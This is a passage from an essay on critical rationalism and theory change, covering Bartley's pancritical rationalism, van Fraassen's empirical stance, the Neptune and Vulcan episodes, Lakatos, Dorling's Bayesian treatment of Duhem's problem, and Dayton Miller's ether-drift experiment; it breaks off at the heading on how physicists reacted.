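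Bartley's rationalist therefore holds every position open to criticism, including rationalism itself, and never ends an argument by appealing to faith. Bartley first called this view comprehensively critical rationalism and later pancritical rationalism. He could accept line 1 of the *tu quoque* if the word "commitment" were removed. Everyone does start from unjustified positions, but a rationalist protects none of them from criticism, so the theologian who says "you too" is wrong to attribute his own kind of commitment to the rationalist.

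Bartley compared his rationalist to a democracy, which can vote to abolish itself. The rationalist agrees in advance to consider arguments against rationalism, and one of them might persuade him to abandon it.

David Miller adopted most of this. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007), he complains that readers have made too much of the word "faith", since Popper allows in the same passage that one may adopt rationalism tentatively. Becoming a rationalist does not require a commitment to remain one. Miller would replace the question "Why should we be rational?", which is a request for justification, with the question of what is objectionable about being rational. The new question can be answered, even if only with "nothing so far", but Miller insists that this answer does not justify rationalism either.

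Not every Popperian thinks that Bartley improved on Popper. Diller (2015), in *Pancritical rationalism*, points out that the first edition of *The Open Society* already contains the sentence "Any assumption can, in principle, be criticized". He thinks that Popper called the choice of reason irrational because it is a moral decision, and that Bartley lost something by leaving the morality out. Bartley saw nothing wrong with a person becoming a pancritical rationalist by tossing yarrow stalks, an old Chinese method of divination. That is consistent with Popper's view that the origin of a conjecture does not matter. But Diller describes taking arguments seriously as an almost daily struggle against the wish to ignore inconvenient ones, and it is hard to see why anybody who became a rationalist by chance would keep up that struggle.

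"Open to criticism" may also come to mean too little. If criticising a statement only means finding another that is incompatible with it, the critic can always use its negation, and then an astrologer's claims are as open to criticism as a physicist's. Lakatos had this problem in mind when he asked what the criticism of Popper's criterion would be. Bartley, however, wanted critics to ask whether a theory solves the problem it was meant to solve or merely shifts it, whether it does so better than its rivals, and whether it creates worse difficulties. Any philosophy, including Bartley's, can fail on any of these counts.

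### Can Bartley lose?

Watkins doubted this last claim. In *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism* (1969), he granted that Bartley had raised an important problem, whether anyone can hold rationalism in a way that meets its own requirements. But he objected that no criticism could defeat Bartley's solution. If a critic finds a serious fault in it, Bartley can welcome the attack as further evidence that he was right, because he has always said that his position is open to criticism and the critic has just shown that it is. Popper had made much the same complaint about Freudians and Marxists.

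The objection runs two claims together. Write them as

$$A:\ \text{all positions are open to criticism} \qquad\qquad B:\ A \text{ is open to criticism}$$

A critic who refutes $A$ does confirm $B$, but Bartley loses anyway, because $A$ is the position he was defending. "All swans are white" was also open to criticism, and the discovery of black swans still refuted it.

That still leaves $B$ looking suspiciously safe, and the American philosopher John Post turned its safety into an argument against $A$. Bartley printed a short version in the second edition of his book, and The Popperian Podcast (2025) reproduces it. With the steps written out, the argument runs as follows:

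1. $A$ is itself a position, so $A$ implies $B$.
2. Therefore, if $B$ is false, $A$ is false.
3. Suppose somebody produces an argument that shows $B$ to be false.
4. By line 2, the same argument shows $A$ to be false.
5. Showing that $A$ is false is a way of criticising $A$, so $A$ is open to criticism.
6. But that is just what $B$ states, so $B$ is true, which contradicts line 3.
7. So nobody can produce an argument that shows $B$ to be false, and $B$ is not open to criticism.
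8. $B$ is a position too, and if $A$ were true, $B$ would be open to criticism. So $A$ is false.

The printed version skips a step when it concludes that if $B$ is false, then $B$ is true. $B$ might be false without anyone ever having an argument that shows it, and line 5 requires such an argument to exist. The paradox as stated above avoids this mistake, and whether it works depends on what "open to criticism" means.

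It could mean that somebody could, in principle, show the position to be false. On this reading every line holds and $A$ is false. But $A$ would be false on this reading even without the argument, because nobody could show that 7 + 5 is not 12. Kelly makes this point in *A Pancritical Paradox?*, a post on a blog for critical rationalists.

Or it could mean that the people who hold the position will listen to objections and will give it up if they cannot answer them. This is closer to Bartley's definition, which describes how a person holds beliefs. The argument then fails at line 5, because an excellent argument against $A$ does not show that anybody who believes $A$ is willing to listen to it. Line 7 also fails, because critics can raise objections to $B$ and Bartley can consider them, even if none of them could succeed.

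Bartley replied along these lines. In lines quoted in a mailing-list post, *The retreat to commitment*, he says that Post's "uncriticizable" statement is criticizable after all. He also denies that Post has found an antinomy, an argument that leads from apparently sound premises to a contradiction. He calls Post's argument a "veridical paradox", the logician W. V. Quine's term for a surprising argument whose conclusion is simply true. The two replies are hard to reconcile, since the conclusion of Post's argument is that $A$ is false. The first reply is better, provided Bartley gives up any suggestion that every statement might turn out to be false.

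Miller instead distinguished positions from statements. A rationalist has to keep the positions she takes up open to criticism, but need not do the same separately for everything they imply. Newton's theory, for example, is falsifiable, yet it implies that the moon either will or will not go off at a tangent, which no observation could contradict. Nobody thinks worse of the theory for that. Similarly, $B$ may be a harmless consequence of $A$, and anyone who wants to attack $B$ can attack $A$. But there is no clear rule for what counts as a position. Post could announce that he personally holds $B$, as a considered view about Bartley, and it would then seem to be as much a position as any other. The dispute continues, and Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, responds to another attempt to settle it.

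### Whether logic is exempt

Bartley was less consistent about logic. He thought that logic could not be tested, because criticism depends on deduction. This sounds like the kind of exemption he had promised to avoid. The physicist Oliver Heaviside had said that logic is invincible because one must use logic to criticise it.

Miller disagrees with both of them. In his lecture slides, *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007), he answers Heaviside that nobody concludes that physics is invincible from the fact that one must use physics to defeat it. His argument depends on the difference between begging the question and reducing a claim to absurdity. An argument that assumes a rule of inference in order to support that rule is worthless. But if a critic can use a rule $R$ alone to derive a counterexample to $R$, a case in which it leads from truths to a falsehood, then $R$ is invalid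 if it is valid, and is therefore invalid, even though the critic relied on it. Miller compares this with using a mercury thermometer, which itself relies on thermal expansion, to test the law that metals expand in proportion to temperature. A result that conflicted with the law would still count against it, although a result that agreed with the law would prove little.

This answers Heaviside's remark for any single rule. It is less clear what would follow if somebody discredited all the rules at once, because the step from "reasoning is no good" to "so I should stop reasoning" is itself reasoning. Miller asks how rationalists would respond to a successful criticism of reason and leaves the question open. Agassi's answer seems sensible. He distinguishes a broad commitment to having some logic from a commitment to any particular system of it. Logicians have repaired the details many times,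 and a rationalist who found a fault would look for a better logic instead of giving up logic. Only the broad commitment remains of Popper's "faith", and it doesn't help the theologian, because a commitment to logic in general doesn't protect any particular belief about the world.

*A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism* (Hauptli, 1991) raises a related objection. Pancritical rationalists must accept every criticism tentatively, since they regard nothing as beyond further criticism. Suppose they meet a successful criticism of pancritical rationalism itself. If they abandon their position, they are no longer bound to keep examining the argument that defeated it, so they have not accepted that argument tentatively. If they keep their position, they were dogmatically committed to it all along. Hauptli concludes that criticism has a limit in either case.

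But the requirement to accept criticism tentatively binds pancritical rationalists only while they hold that position, and Bartley never claimed that it binds people who give it up. If a democracy votes to abolish itself, the vote is still democratic, even if the citizens regret it and never vote again. Someone who gives up the word "all" in $A$ can also keep listening to arguments. She might conclude that nearly everything is open to criticism, and then change her mind again.

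### Agassi on the quarrel

The disagreement ended badly when Bartley called Popper a fideist and Popper took offence. Agassi's account is useful because he sides with neither man and says what each got right.

According to Agassi, Popper made two changes to the older rationalism when only one was needed. He lowered the standard of rationality from proof to openness to criticism, and he also conceded that the choice of reason rests on faith. Bartley noticed that the lower standard makes the concession unnecessary. The older rationalism could not be proved, so it failed its own standard, but a rationalism that requires only openness to criticism may well be open to criticism itself. Agassi considers this conclusive and thinks Popper should have said so. Popper instead claimed that Bartley had merely found better words for what Popper had meant all along. Bartley's mistake was to treat this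 successful criticism as if it also established his own theory, which Popper was still free to reject.

Agassi also regrets that Popper, in trying to escape Bartley's criticism, dropped a good point he had made in 1945. The point was that even if nobody could answer the *tu quoque*, taking reason on faith would still be better than taking a particular dogma on faith, because people who trust argument can use it to correct their other beliefs.

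His own proposal is to treat rationalism as a working hypothesis, something people assume so that they can get on with a discussion. They need no faith to adopt it and might do so "for a lark", though he thinks some working hypotheses last very well. One example is the assumption that our actions can make a difference to public affairs, which we may have a duty to act on even when the outlook is bad. The proposal brings back the moral element that Diller found missing in Bartley, and it amounts to accepting an attitude provisionally.

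Agassi also shows what a serious criticism of critical rationalism would look like, which Lakatos had asked for. He splits the view into two claims, that criticism is binding and that criticism is enough for intellectual progress. The second could be false, and he gives three cases that raise doubts about it. He says that medieval scholastics constantly criticised each other's arguments but made little progress, because they let no one question the framework of their debates. He adds that it is sometimes wise to suspend criticism of a new idea for a while. His third case is that engineers use many theories that are easy to test but patched together ad hoc, and that these interest theoretical scientists less than ideas that are scarcely testable. A critical rationalist can answer the case of the scholastics by asking for as much criticism as possible, including criticism of frameworks. That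 reply makes the claim stronger, and makes it harder to explain why suspending criticism is sometimes wise. Evidence could count against either side in this argument, and neither has to appeal to faith.

Finally, he doubts that individuals choose their starting points the way both men imagined. He says people instead join communities, and he cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that newcomers hardly know what they are committing themselves to.

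Rowbottom and Bueno's *Why advocate pancritical rationalism?* offers a conditional reason for listening to criticism. If some procedures do lead to the truth, even if nobody can prove that they do, a critical rationalist is better off than a dogmatist. She can find out that her procedure is poor and switch to a better one, whereas he will keep the one he started with and must hope that it is good. This argument will not convince someone who thinks that no procedure leads to the truth, but such a person has little to gain from dogma either.

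### Van Fraassen's stance

Bas van Fraassen, a Dutch-born philosopher of science who taught at Princeton, met a similar problem in defending empiricism, the tradition that gives experience the leading part in knowledge. Philosophers usually identify empiricism with a thesis, for instance that experience is our only source of information about the world. In *The Empirical Stance* (2002) he argues that this cannot be right:

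1. Suppose that to be an empiricist is to believe some factual statement $E$ about experience and knowledge.
2. Empiricists admire the way scientists treat factual statements. Anyone may dispute them, and their rivals deserve a hearing.
3. So the denial of $E$ is a legitimate hypothesis, like the denial of any other factual statement.
4. But metaphysicians, whose whole enterprise empiricists want to reject, deny $E$.
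5. So empiricists cannot use $E$ to reject metaphysics out of hand, unless they protect $E$ from the kind of dispute they admire.

Van Fraassen concludes that empiricism is a stance rather than a belief. In his *Reply to LLT/Phil-Studies '03 on The Empirical Stance*, he repeats his definition of a stance as an attitude, a commitment, an approach or a cluster of these, which may include some beliefs. On this view, an empiricist admires scientific inquiry and is impatient with demands for explanations that go behind everything we could observe. An attitude is neither true nor false, so it cannot refute itself. Popper had defended his criterion in much the same way by calling it a proposal.

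A Popperian might not accept that the argument forces anyone to abandon the original position. Line 5 is a problem for empiricists who want to rule out metaphysics before discussion starts. Someone who holds $E$ as a conjecture can let metaphysicians make their case and then try to show that they are wrong. That empiricist would give up the sweeping dismissal of metaphysics that van Fraassen wants to keep.

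It is doubtful that treating empiricism as a stance helps van Fraassen reject metaphysics as a mistake. Two of his critics, Peter Lipton and Paul Teller, objected that it does not. If empiricism is a set of attitudes, then metaphysicians have different attitudes, and it is unclear what error they have made. This is the *tu quoque* again, with "stance" in place of "faith". *Stance relativism* (Chakravartty 2004) connects the dispute with van Fraassen's voluntarism, his view that rationality leaves people free to choose among many positions. The more freedom rationality allows, the less an empiricist can say against people who choose differently.

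Rowbottom compares van Fraassen with Bartley, whom van Fraassen does not discuss. Bartley thought dogmatism lay in committing oneself to an idea, whatever the idea. So Rowbottom asks why adopting attitudes and values come what may should be any less dogmatic than adopting a belief that way. He also asks why empiricists, materialists and metaphysicians should not all adopt the critical attitude, if it is the only undogmatic one.

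Van Fraassen has no good answer to the first question. He protects a thesis from refutation by turning it into a stance, but "dogma" here depends on how people hold something, and they can hold a stance as stubbornly as a creed. The second question suggests a way out. The critical attitude is a stance in van Fraassen's sense, and so perhaps was Popper's "faith in reason", which Cornelissen thinks is better understood as something people do than as something they believe. Unlike other stances, the critical attitude involves a willingness to reconsider stances, including itself. An empiricist who has this attitude escapes the charge of dogma, but merely having no thesis to defend is not enough.

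In practice people do reconsider their stances, usually because of the consequences. Around 1900 the physicist Ernst Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald both rejected atoms, Mach largely because nobody could observe them. Distrust of unobservable things cannot be false, but it committed both men to doing physics and chemistry without atoms. Within a few years, Jean Perrin's experiments on particles suspended in liquid had made that very hard. Ostwald announced in 1909 that he had changed his mind, but Mach apparently never did.

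## Newton's theory and the planets: keeping a theory that fails a test

The charge that scientists cling to theories they should drop under Popper's rules has to be argued from cases. Two of the most cited come from nineteenth-century astronomy, when Uranus and Mercury were found to stray from the paths calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. In both cases most astronomers kept the law and blamed something they had not yet seen, which turned out to be right for Uranus but wrong for Mercury.

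### Uranus and Neptune

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that earlier observers had recorded it as a star more than a dozen times, beginning in 1690. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard tried to fit one orbit to all these positions, allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He failed, so he threw out the old observations as inaccurate and based his tables on the recent ones. Within a few years the planet was drifting from the positions in these tables too. By the mid-1840s it was about two arcminutes from its predicted place, a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon and far more than observing error could explain.

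Astronomers suggested a resisting fluid in space, an unseen moon, a collision with a comet, or a weakening of Newton's law at great distances. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, took the last idea seriously. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each assumed that the law was right and calculated where a further planet would have to be to cause the errors. Le Verrier's letter reached the Berlin observatory on 23 September 1846, and Johann Galle found Neptune that night. It was 57 arcminutes from the predicted spot, according to *Methodology*, a chapter by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

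Jeffrey uses a calculation by the mathematician George Pólya to show how strongly this success supported the theory. The known planets all move in nearly the same plane, so we can treat the new planet's position as a point on a circle. The chance that a random point on the circle lies within one degree of the predicted position is 2/360, or 1/180. If a hypothesis implies a prediction $C$, then observing $C$ multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by $1/P(C)$, which is 180 here. Popper would have refused to call the result a probability but would have agreed that the test was severe.

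Le Verrier's prediction was luckier than Pólya suggests in saying that Neptune had roughly the predicted mass and orbit. Le Verrier predicted a planet that took about 217 years to circle the Sun. Neptune takes 165 and has about half the mass he predicted. Uranus overtook Neptune around 1822, and Neptune's pull on it in the decades before and after could be used to work out the unknown planet's direction much more precisely than its distance. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident. But the unknown planet did exist, and its true mass and orbit accounted for the motion of Uranus.

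### Mercury and Vulcan

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a smaller discrepancy. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. He calculated that the pull of the other planets should move it 527 arcseconds a century, but timings of Mercury's passages across the Sun gave 565. In 1882 Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer, raised the discrepancy from 38 arcseconds to 43. At that rate it would take more than four thousand years to add up to the width of the full Moon, but the timings were precise enough to show it.

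Le Verrier considered assuming that Venus was about a tenth heavier, but this would have upset the calculated motion of the Earth. He proposed instead that a planet, or a swarm of small bodies, circled inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then wrote to him to say he had seen a black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and announced the discovery in January 1860. The planet was named Vulcan. Emmanuel Liais, who had been watching the Sun from Brazil at the same time, said he had seen nothing. Le Verrier predicted another crossing for 22 March 1877, but nobody saw one. He still believed in the planet when he died that September.

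Two observers reported unknown objects near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but they had probably seen stars. By 1908 astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California had photographed three more eclipses and found no body large enough to explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. By then many other astronomers preferred Hugo von Seeliger's 1906 proposal that the discrepancy was caused by the thin dust that produces the zodiacal light, a faint glow sometimes visible after sunset.

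On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the excess without any unseen matter. In each orbit the perihelion advances by the extra angle

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^{2}a(1-e^{2})}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass of the Sun, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the long axis of the orbit and $e$ its eccentricity. For Mercury this is about 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits a century make 43. Nothing in the formula can be adjusted to fit.

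Einstein himself had kept a theory that failed this test. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the advance from an earlier version of his theory and got 18 arcseconds. He kept working with that version for two more years, and the wrong figure for Mercury was only one of his reasons for giving it up.

### Changing the law instead

Newton's law was open to question during this time. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut found that it seemed to predict only half the observed turning of the Moon's orbit, and he proposed adding a term to the law that would matter at short distances. He withdrew the proposal in 1749, after finding that the error was in his own approximation.

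In 1894 Asaph Hall, the American astronomer who had discovered the moons of Mars, suggested altering the exponent. Suppose that gravity weakens with distance $r$ as $1/r^{2+\delta}$ instead of $1/r^{2}$. On a nearly circular orbit, a planet then travels from one perihelion to the next through an angle of

$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} \approx 2\pi\left(1+\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

so its perihelion advances by $\pi\delta$ radians, or $648{,}000\,\delta$ arcseconds, in every orbit. To get 43 arcseconds from 415 orbits, $\delta$ must be about 0.00000016. Newcomb provisionally adopted almost exactly this value in 1895.

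Hall's change could also be tested on the Moon. The Moon goes round the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so the same $\delta$ should turn its orbit by nearly 140 extra arcseconds in that time. By 1903, Ernest Brown's new theory of the Moon's motion had ruled out a shift that large, and astronomers dropped the idea.

Reputable astronomers could thus propose changing the most successful law in science, and a leading colleague used the change in his own work. The proposal failed because it gave the wrong motion for the Moon. This episode fits Popper's account better than his critics usually allow. But such proposals were rare, and Le Verrier regarded altering the law as a last resort.

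### Putnam's objection and the rule against ad hoc changes

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used both planets against Popper in 1974, starting from Duhem's problem. To calculate an orbit from the law of gravitation, astronomers must also assume that no other bodies are near enough to matter, that gravity is the only force acting, and that the space between the bodies is empty. They often trust these assumptions less than they trust the law, and they know that some of them are strictly false. So when the prediction fails, it would be foolish to conclude that the law is false.

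Putnam added a point about what scientists are usually doing. Popper pictured them deriving a prediction and checking it. Putnam thought that they more often start with a law and an awkward fact and look for whatever assumption would connect the two:

$$\text{law} + \text{?} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{fact}$$

The missing assumption about Uranus was that another planet, Neptune, was pulling on it. Astronomers never found such an assumption for Mercury, but they kept Newton's law anyway until a better theory came along. Putnam thought they were right to keep it. If he was right, the law's logical form protected it, since it implied no observations without further assumptions, and so did the attitude of the people who used it.

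Popper's answer was the rule that scientists may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. Le Verrier's hypothesis of a new planet satisfied the rule because astronomers could point a telescope at the predicted position. A hypothesis about a mysterious influence that acts only on Uranus and has no other effects would have broken it. Yet Popper admitted in 1974 that the unseen planet had at first shielded Newton's theory. This had turned out well, he said, because astronomers could look for the planet, and he concluded that some dogmatism is fruitful even in science. By "dogmatism" he meant a stubborn attitude.

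Critics complain that Popper's rule concedes too much. It permits the Vulcan hypothesis, which was as testable as the Neptune hypothesis, and it also permits whatever testable idea comes after Vulcan fails. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, illustrates this with an invented story. A small planet strays from its Newtonian path, and a physicist proposes an unseen body and has a bigger telescope built to look for it. When nothing turns up, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the body, and sends a satellite to detect the dust. When the satellite finds no dust, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each suggestion can be tested and each fails, but the physicist never has to doubt Newton's theory.

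Popper could reply that the physicist learns something every time, as astronomers did when they established that no planet circles inside Mercury's orbit. Each failure also refutes a whole system, the law together with its latest auxiliary hypothesis. That is true, but it makes only the system provisional, not the law. Someone could follow the rule exactly for a lifetime and never be ready to give up the theory, which Popper elsewhere called upholding a theory dogmatically.

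### Lakatos's core and belt

Lakatos accepted that scientists protect their main ideas and tried to say when they do it well. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members have decided not to blame when a prediction fails. For Newtonians these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Researchers instead change the "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, such as those about unseen bodies or instruments.

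A programme also has a plan for improving its own models, which Lakatos calls the positive heuristic. Newton started with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed Sun. His third law ruled out a fixed Sun, so he let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, and let the balls spin and wobble. He began to look anxiously at the data only when he came to the planets' pulls on one another. He knew each model was false when he made it. Lakatos concludes that researchers learn little they did not expect from refuting one of these models.

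Lakatos judges how well researchers protect a core by the series of theories they produce as they change the belt. He calls the series theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts an unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. A series that fails in either respect is degenerating. He requires every change to predict something new but asks for success only now and then, because a good programme may go through a long run of defeats. He acknowledges that this leaves "sufficient rational scope for dogmatic adherence to a programme".

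By this standard Neptune was a success on both counts. The Vulcan hypothesis predicted something new, but the prediction was false, and the dust hypothesis mainly fitted a figure astronomers already had. Astronomers still had good reason to be patient, because the same strategy kept working elsewhere. In 1844 Friedrich Bessel inferred from a wobble in the motion of Sirius that the star had an unseen companion, and Alvan Graham Clark saw it through a new telescope in 1862. Anyone who gave up Newton's law over Mercury in 1859 would also have had no theory nearly as good to replace it.

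Lakatos says that only Einstein's better explanation turned Mercury's orbit from a "dull anomaly" into a refutation of Newton. He puts the delay at eighty-five years, although only fifty-six passed between Le Verrier's report and Einstein's calculation. Hall's exponent is a harder problem for him. On his account, the law of gravitation is in the core, which Newtonians treat as off limits, yet Hall and Newcomb altered the law and remained Newtonians. Lakatos could say that the core contained only the vaguer idea that bodies attract one another by some force that depends on distance. But then historians are deciding afterwards what the core was, and they can always define it as whatever people had not changed.

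### Dorling's calculation

The philosopher Jon Dorling thought that ordinary probability theory could show why a failed prediction may do a theory so little harm. His example, published in 1979, was the motion of the Moon. Ancient eclipse records suggest that the Moon is very slowly speeding up in its orbit. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this effect from Newton's law, and astronomers hailed the result as a triumph. In 1853 Adams, who had earlier predicted Neptune, found that Laplace's calculation was incomplete and that the law explained only about half the effect. The same observation now contradicted the theory, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They gave up an assumption they had hardly noticed making, that tides and other disturbances do not appreciably affect the Earth's rotation. If tides slow the Earth's rotation and lengthen the day, the Moon will seem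 to speed up.

Call Newton's theory $T$, the assumption about the Earth's rotation $A$, and the observed result $E$. Dorling supposed that an astronomer of the time gave $T$ a probability of 0.9 and $A$ a probability of 0.6, and treated them as independent. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, goes over the calculation again and simplifies it. Multiply the starting probability of each combination by how strongly it would lead one to expect $E$, on a scale where 1 stands for the chance of $E$ when some unknown disturbance is at work:

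| Combination | Starting probability | Relative chance of $E$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ true, $A$ true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| $T$ true, $A$ false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| $T$ false, $A$ true | 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.0012 |
| $T$ false, $A$ false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012. By Bayes's theorem, the new probabilities are each combination's share of that total, so

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{0.36}{0.4012} \approx 0.897 \qquad\qquad P(A \mid E) = \frac{0.0012}{0.4012} \approx 0.003$$

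The theory slips from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

Dorling shows that the survival of $T$ depends little on its starting out more probable than $A$. If $T$ starts at 0.6 and $A$ at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067. The figure that matters most is the 1/50, which Dorling chose because he thought nearly all rivals to Newton's theory accounted for the Moon's motion just as badly. Some would produce no lasting acceleration, and others, such as theories in which gravity takes time to travel, tended to produce far too much. He thought it generous to assume that two per cent of rivals would give an effect of about the right size.

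Dorling therefore thinks that people who see dogmatism in such cases mistake a reasonable response to the evidence for stubbornness. But he says the same behaviour would be unreasonable in defence of Marx's theory, which predicted that workers under capitalism would become poorer. They became richer, as almost any rival theory would have led people to expect, so blaming an auxiliary hypothesis could not save Marx's theory from serious damage.

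Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls this a homework problem in which the verdict is given and the task is to find probabilities that produce it. If the numbers for $T$ and $A$ were swapped, the same calculation would count against the theory instead. Bayes's theorem does not show which numbers anyone ought to have used, and a starting value of 0.9 for Newton leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of. She also objects to the final probability of 0.003 for the auxiliary. Astronomers had a reason not to condemn Newton's theory when the prediction failed, since they had never properly tested the auxiliary. But the failure did not entitle them to be almost certain that the auxiliary was false, because they needed separate evidence about tides to conclude that.

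The case of Mercury supports Mayo's last point. If $A$ is now the assumption that nothing unseen is disturbing the planet, and Dorling's other numbers stay the same, an astronomer of 1859 would have become more than 99 per cent sure that something unseen was disturbing it. But the third row of the table turned out to be correct, and the calculation gives that row a probability of 0.003.

The method does better once the searches have failed. If they raise $A$ to 0.99 and the share of rivals that predict the result for Mercury stays at 1/50, the result lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.75, which is noticeable but not disastrous. If every serious rival predicts the result, so that the share is 1, the probability drops to about 0.08. General relativity made roughly this difference, which gives Lakatos's remark about dull anomalies a precise sense. The example also shows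 the weakness Mayo pointed out, because nobody in 1900 could have said how much probability to reserve for Einstein's theory.

Hartmann (2024) thinks that the Bayesian approach is making progress in the study of scientific method, but doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution. The solution is consistent with Lakatos's account of what happened. But Dorling's version of Bayesianism takes a scientist's starting beliefs as given, so it provides no grounds for calling anyone dogmatic who is stubborn enough at the start. A Newtonian who begins at 0.9999 instead of 0.9 is still 99 per cent confident after the searches have failed and every rival has predicted the right answer for Mercury.

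### How long may a scientist hold out?

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that Lakatos could not object to it either. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. Feyerabend argued that without a time limit, Lakatos's standards therefore never require anyone to abandon a programme and are only a "verbal ornament".

There is no sensible limit on how long astronomers may keep a theory that fails a test. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones during the year. Copernicus published his system in 1543, and astronomers first measured such a shift in 1838. A limit short enough to have made them give up Newton's law because of Mercury's orbit would also have made them give up the idea that the Earth moves, long before 1838.

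Lakatos set no time limit. He replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do. A scientist may keep working in a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as he does not deny its poor record. Lakatos wrote that it is "perfectly rational to play a risky game" but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. On this view, a scientist's attitude becomes dogmatic when he refuses to assess the programme's record honestly, however long he has worked in it.

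Most of the astronomers do well by that test. They published the 43 arcseconds, looked for Vulcan and reported that they could not find it. Le Verrier does less well, because he kept trusting poor sightings of Vulcan. But he was clinging to an auxiliary hypothesis, and he named a date on which others could check it.

The answer works for private conviction, but Lakatos also said that journal editors should refuse papers from a degenerating programme and that foundations should refuse it money. He expected such papers to contain mostly restatements and ad hoc repairs. Editors and foundations have to decide at a particular time, so they need to know when a programme has had long enough, and Lakatos had declined to say. Their refusal may also prevent the recovery that he said was always possible. He admitted that such decisions would be controversial and would need common sense, and he wanted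 a way to appeal them. That is reasonable, but it means that his standards can guide a judgment without settling it. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos was an anarchist in disguise, and dedicated *Against Method* (1975) to him as a "fellow-anarchist".

Dorling's calculation suggests asking how easily other theories explain the result and whether anyone has tested the assumption being blamed, instead of how many years have passed. Both answers can change, and they did so again for Mercury. In the 1960s the American physicist Robert Dicke suspected that the Sun was slightly flattened, which would account for a few of the 43 arcseconds and leave Einstein's theory predicting too much. Dicke and Carl Brans had a rival theory that predicted a smaller advance. Dorling thinks Dicke was right to treat the exact agreement between Einstein's figure and the accepted one as weak evidence against Einstein,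 because astronomers had revised such figures so often. Laser measurements of the distance to the Moon later counted against the rival theory, and physicists gave it up.

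## Ether drift and fast neutrinos: rejecting a result that contradicts a theory

The astronomers who kept Newton's law in spite of Mercury accepted the measurements and looked for another explanation of the discrepancy. A scientist can also protect a theory by refusing to believe the measurement. Most physicists did this in 1925, when Dayton Miller announced that he had detected the Earth's motion through the ether, and again in 2011, when a team in Italy timed neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Both results contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity. Both were mistaken, but many physicists had rejected them before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

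### Miller on Mount Wilson

Nineteenth-century physicists thought of light as a wave in the ether, a medium that filled all space. The Earth moves round the Sun at 30 km/s, so an ether wind ought to blow past it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this wind in Cleveland with an interferometer. The instrument splits a beam of light, sends the halves along two arms at right angles, and brings them back together to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. A return trip along the wind should take slightly longer than one across it. Turning the instrument through a right angle swaps the arms, which should shift the pattern by

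$$N \approx \frac{2L}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{v^2}{c^2}$$

fringe widths, where $L$ is the length of an arm, $\lambda$ the wavelength, $v$ the speed of the wind and $c$ the speed of light. Michelson and Morley saw much less than they expected. Relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, implies that the shift is exactly zero.

Dayton Miller, a physicist at the Case School of Applied Science in Cleveland (not the philosopher David Miller), did not believe anyone had ever measured an ether drift of exactly zero. In *The Ether-Drift Experiment and the Determination of the Absolute Motion* (1933), he recalculated the 1887 figures and got an ether wind of 8 or 9 km/s. He thought thick walls, or the Earth itself, might drag the ether along, so he took a bigger interferometer up Mount Wilson in California and housed it in a hut with canvas windows.

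The instrument was a steel cross floating on mercury. Mirrors sent the light back and forth until its path was 112 million wavelengths long, which is the value of $2L/\lambda$ in the formula. An ether wind of 30 km/s should shift the fringes by 1.1 widths, and one of 10 km/s by 0.12. As the cross slowly turned, Miller walked round with it, looking through a telescope, and called out the position of the central fringe to a tenth of a fringe at sixteen points in each turn. An assistant wrote the numbers down. Twenty turns made a run. Miller (1934), in *Nature*, put the total for 1925 and 1926 at about 200,000 readings.

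Miller found a shift that repeated every half-turn, as an ether wind would cause, and that corresponded to about 10 km/s. He had wrapped the metal in cork, tried a base of concrete and brass to rule out magnetism, and aimed electric heaters at the instrument in Cleveland. He concluded that heat could not be causing the effect. On 29 December 1925 he addressed a meeting in Kansas City as president of the American Physical Society. A newspaper cable, *MILLER v. EINSTEIN*, quotes him as saying, "My work annuls the second postulate of the Einstein Theory."

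The result was awkward for Miller's own theory too. He inferred from how the effect changed with the time of day and the season that the solar system was moving at 200 km/s or more. By the formula, an ether wind that strong could shift the fringes by about fifty widths, but he was seeing about a tenth of one. He supposed that the instrument shrank in the direction of motion and so hid nearly all of the effect, but in 1933 he still listed the "reduced velocity" as unexplained. He had also reversed his conclusion about the solar system's direction of travel, from toward a point in the northern sky to toward one in the southern.

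### How physicists reacted

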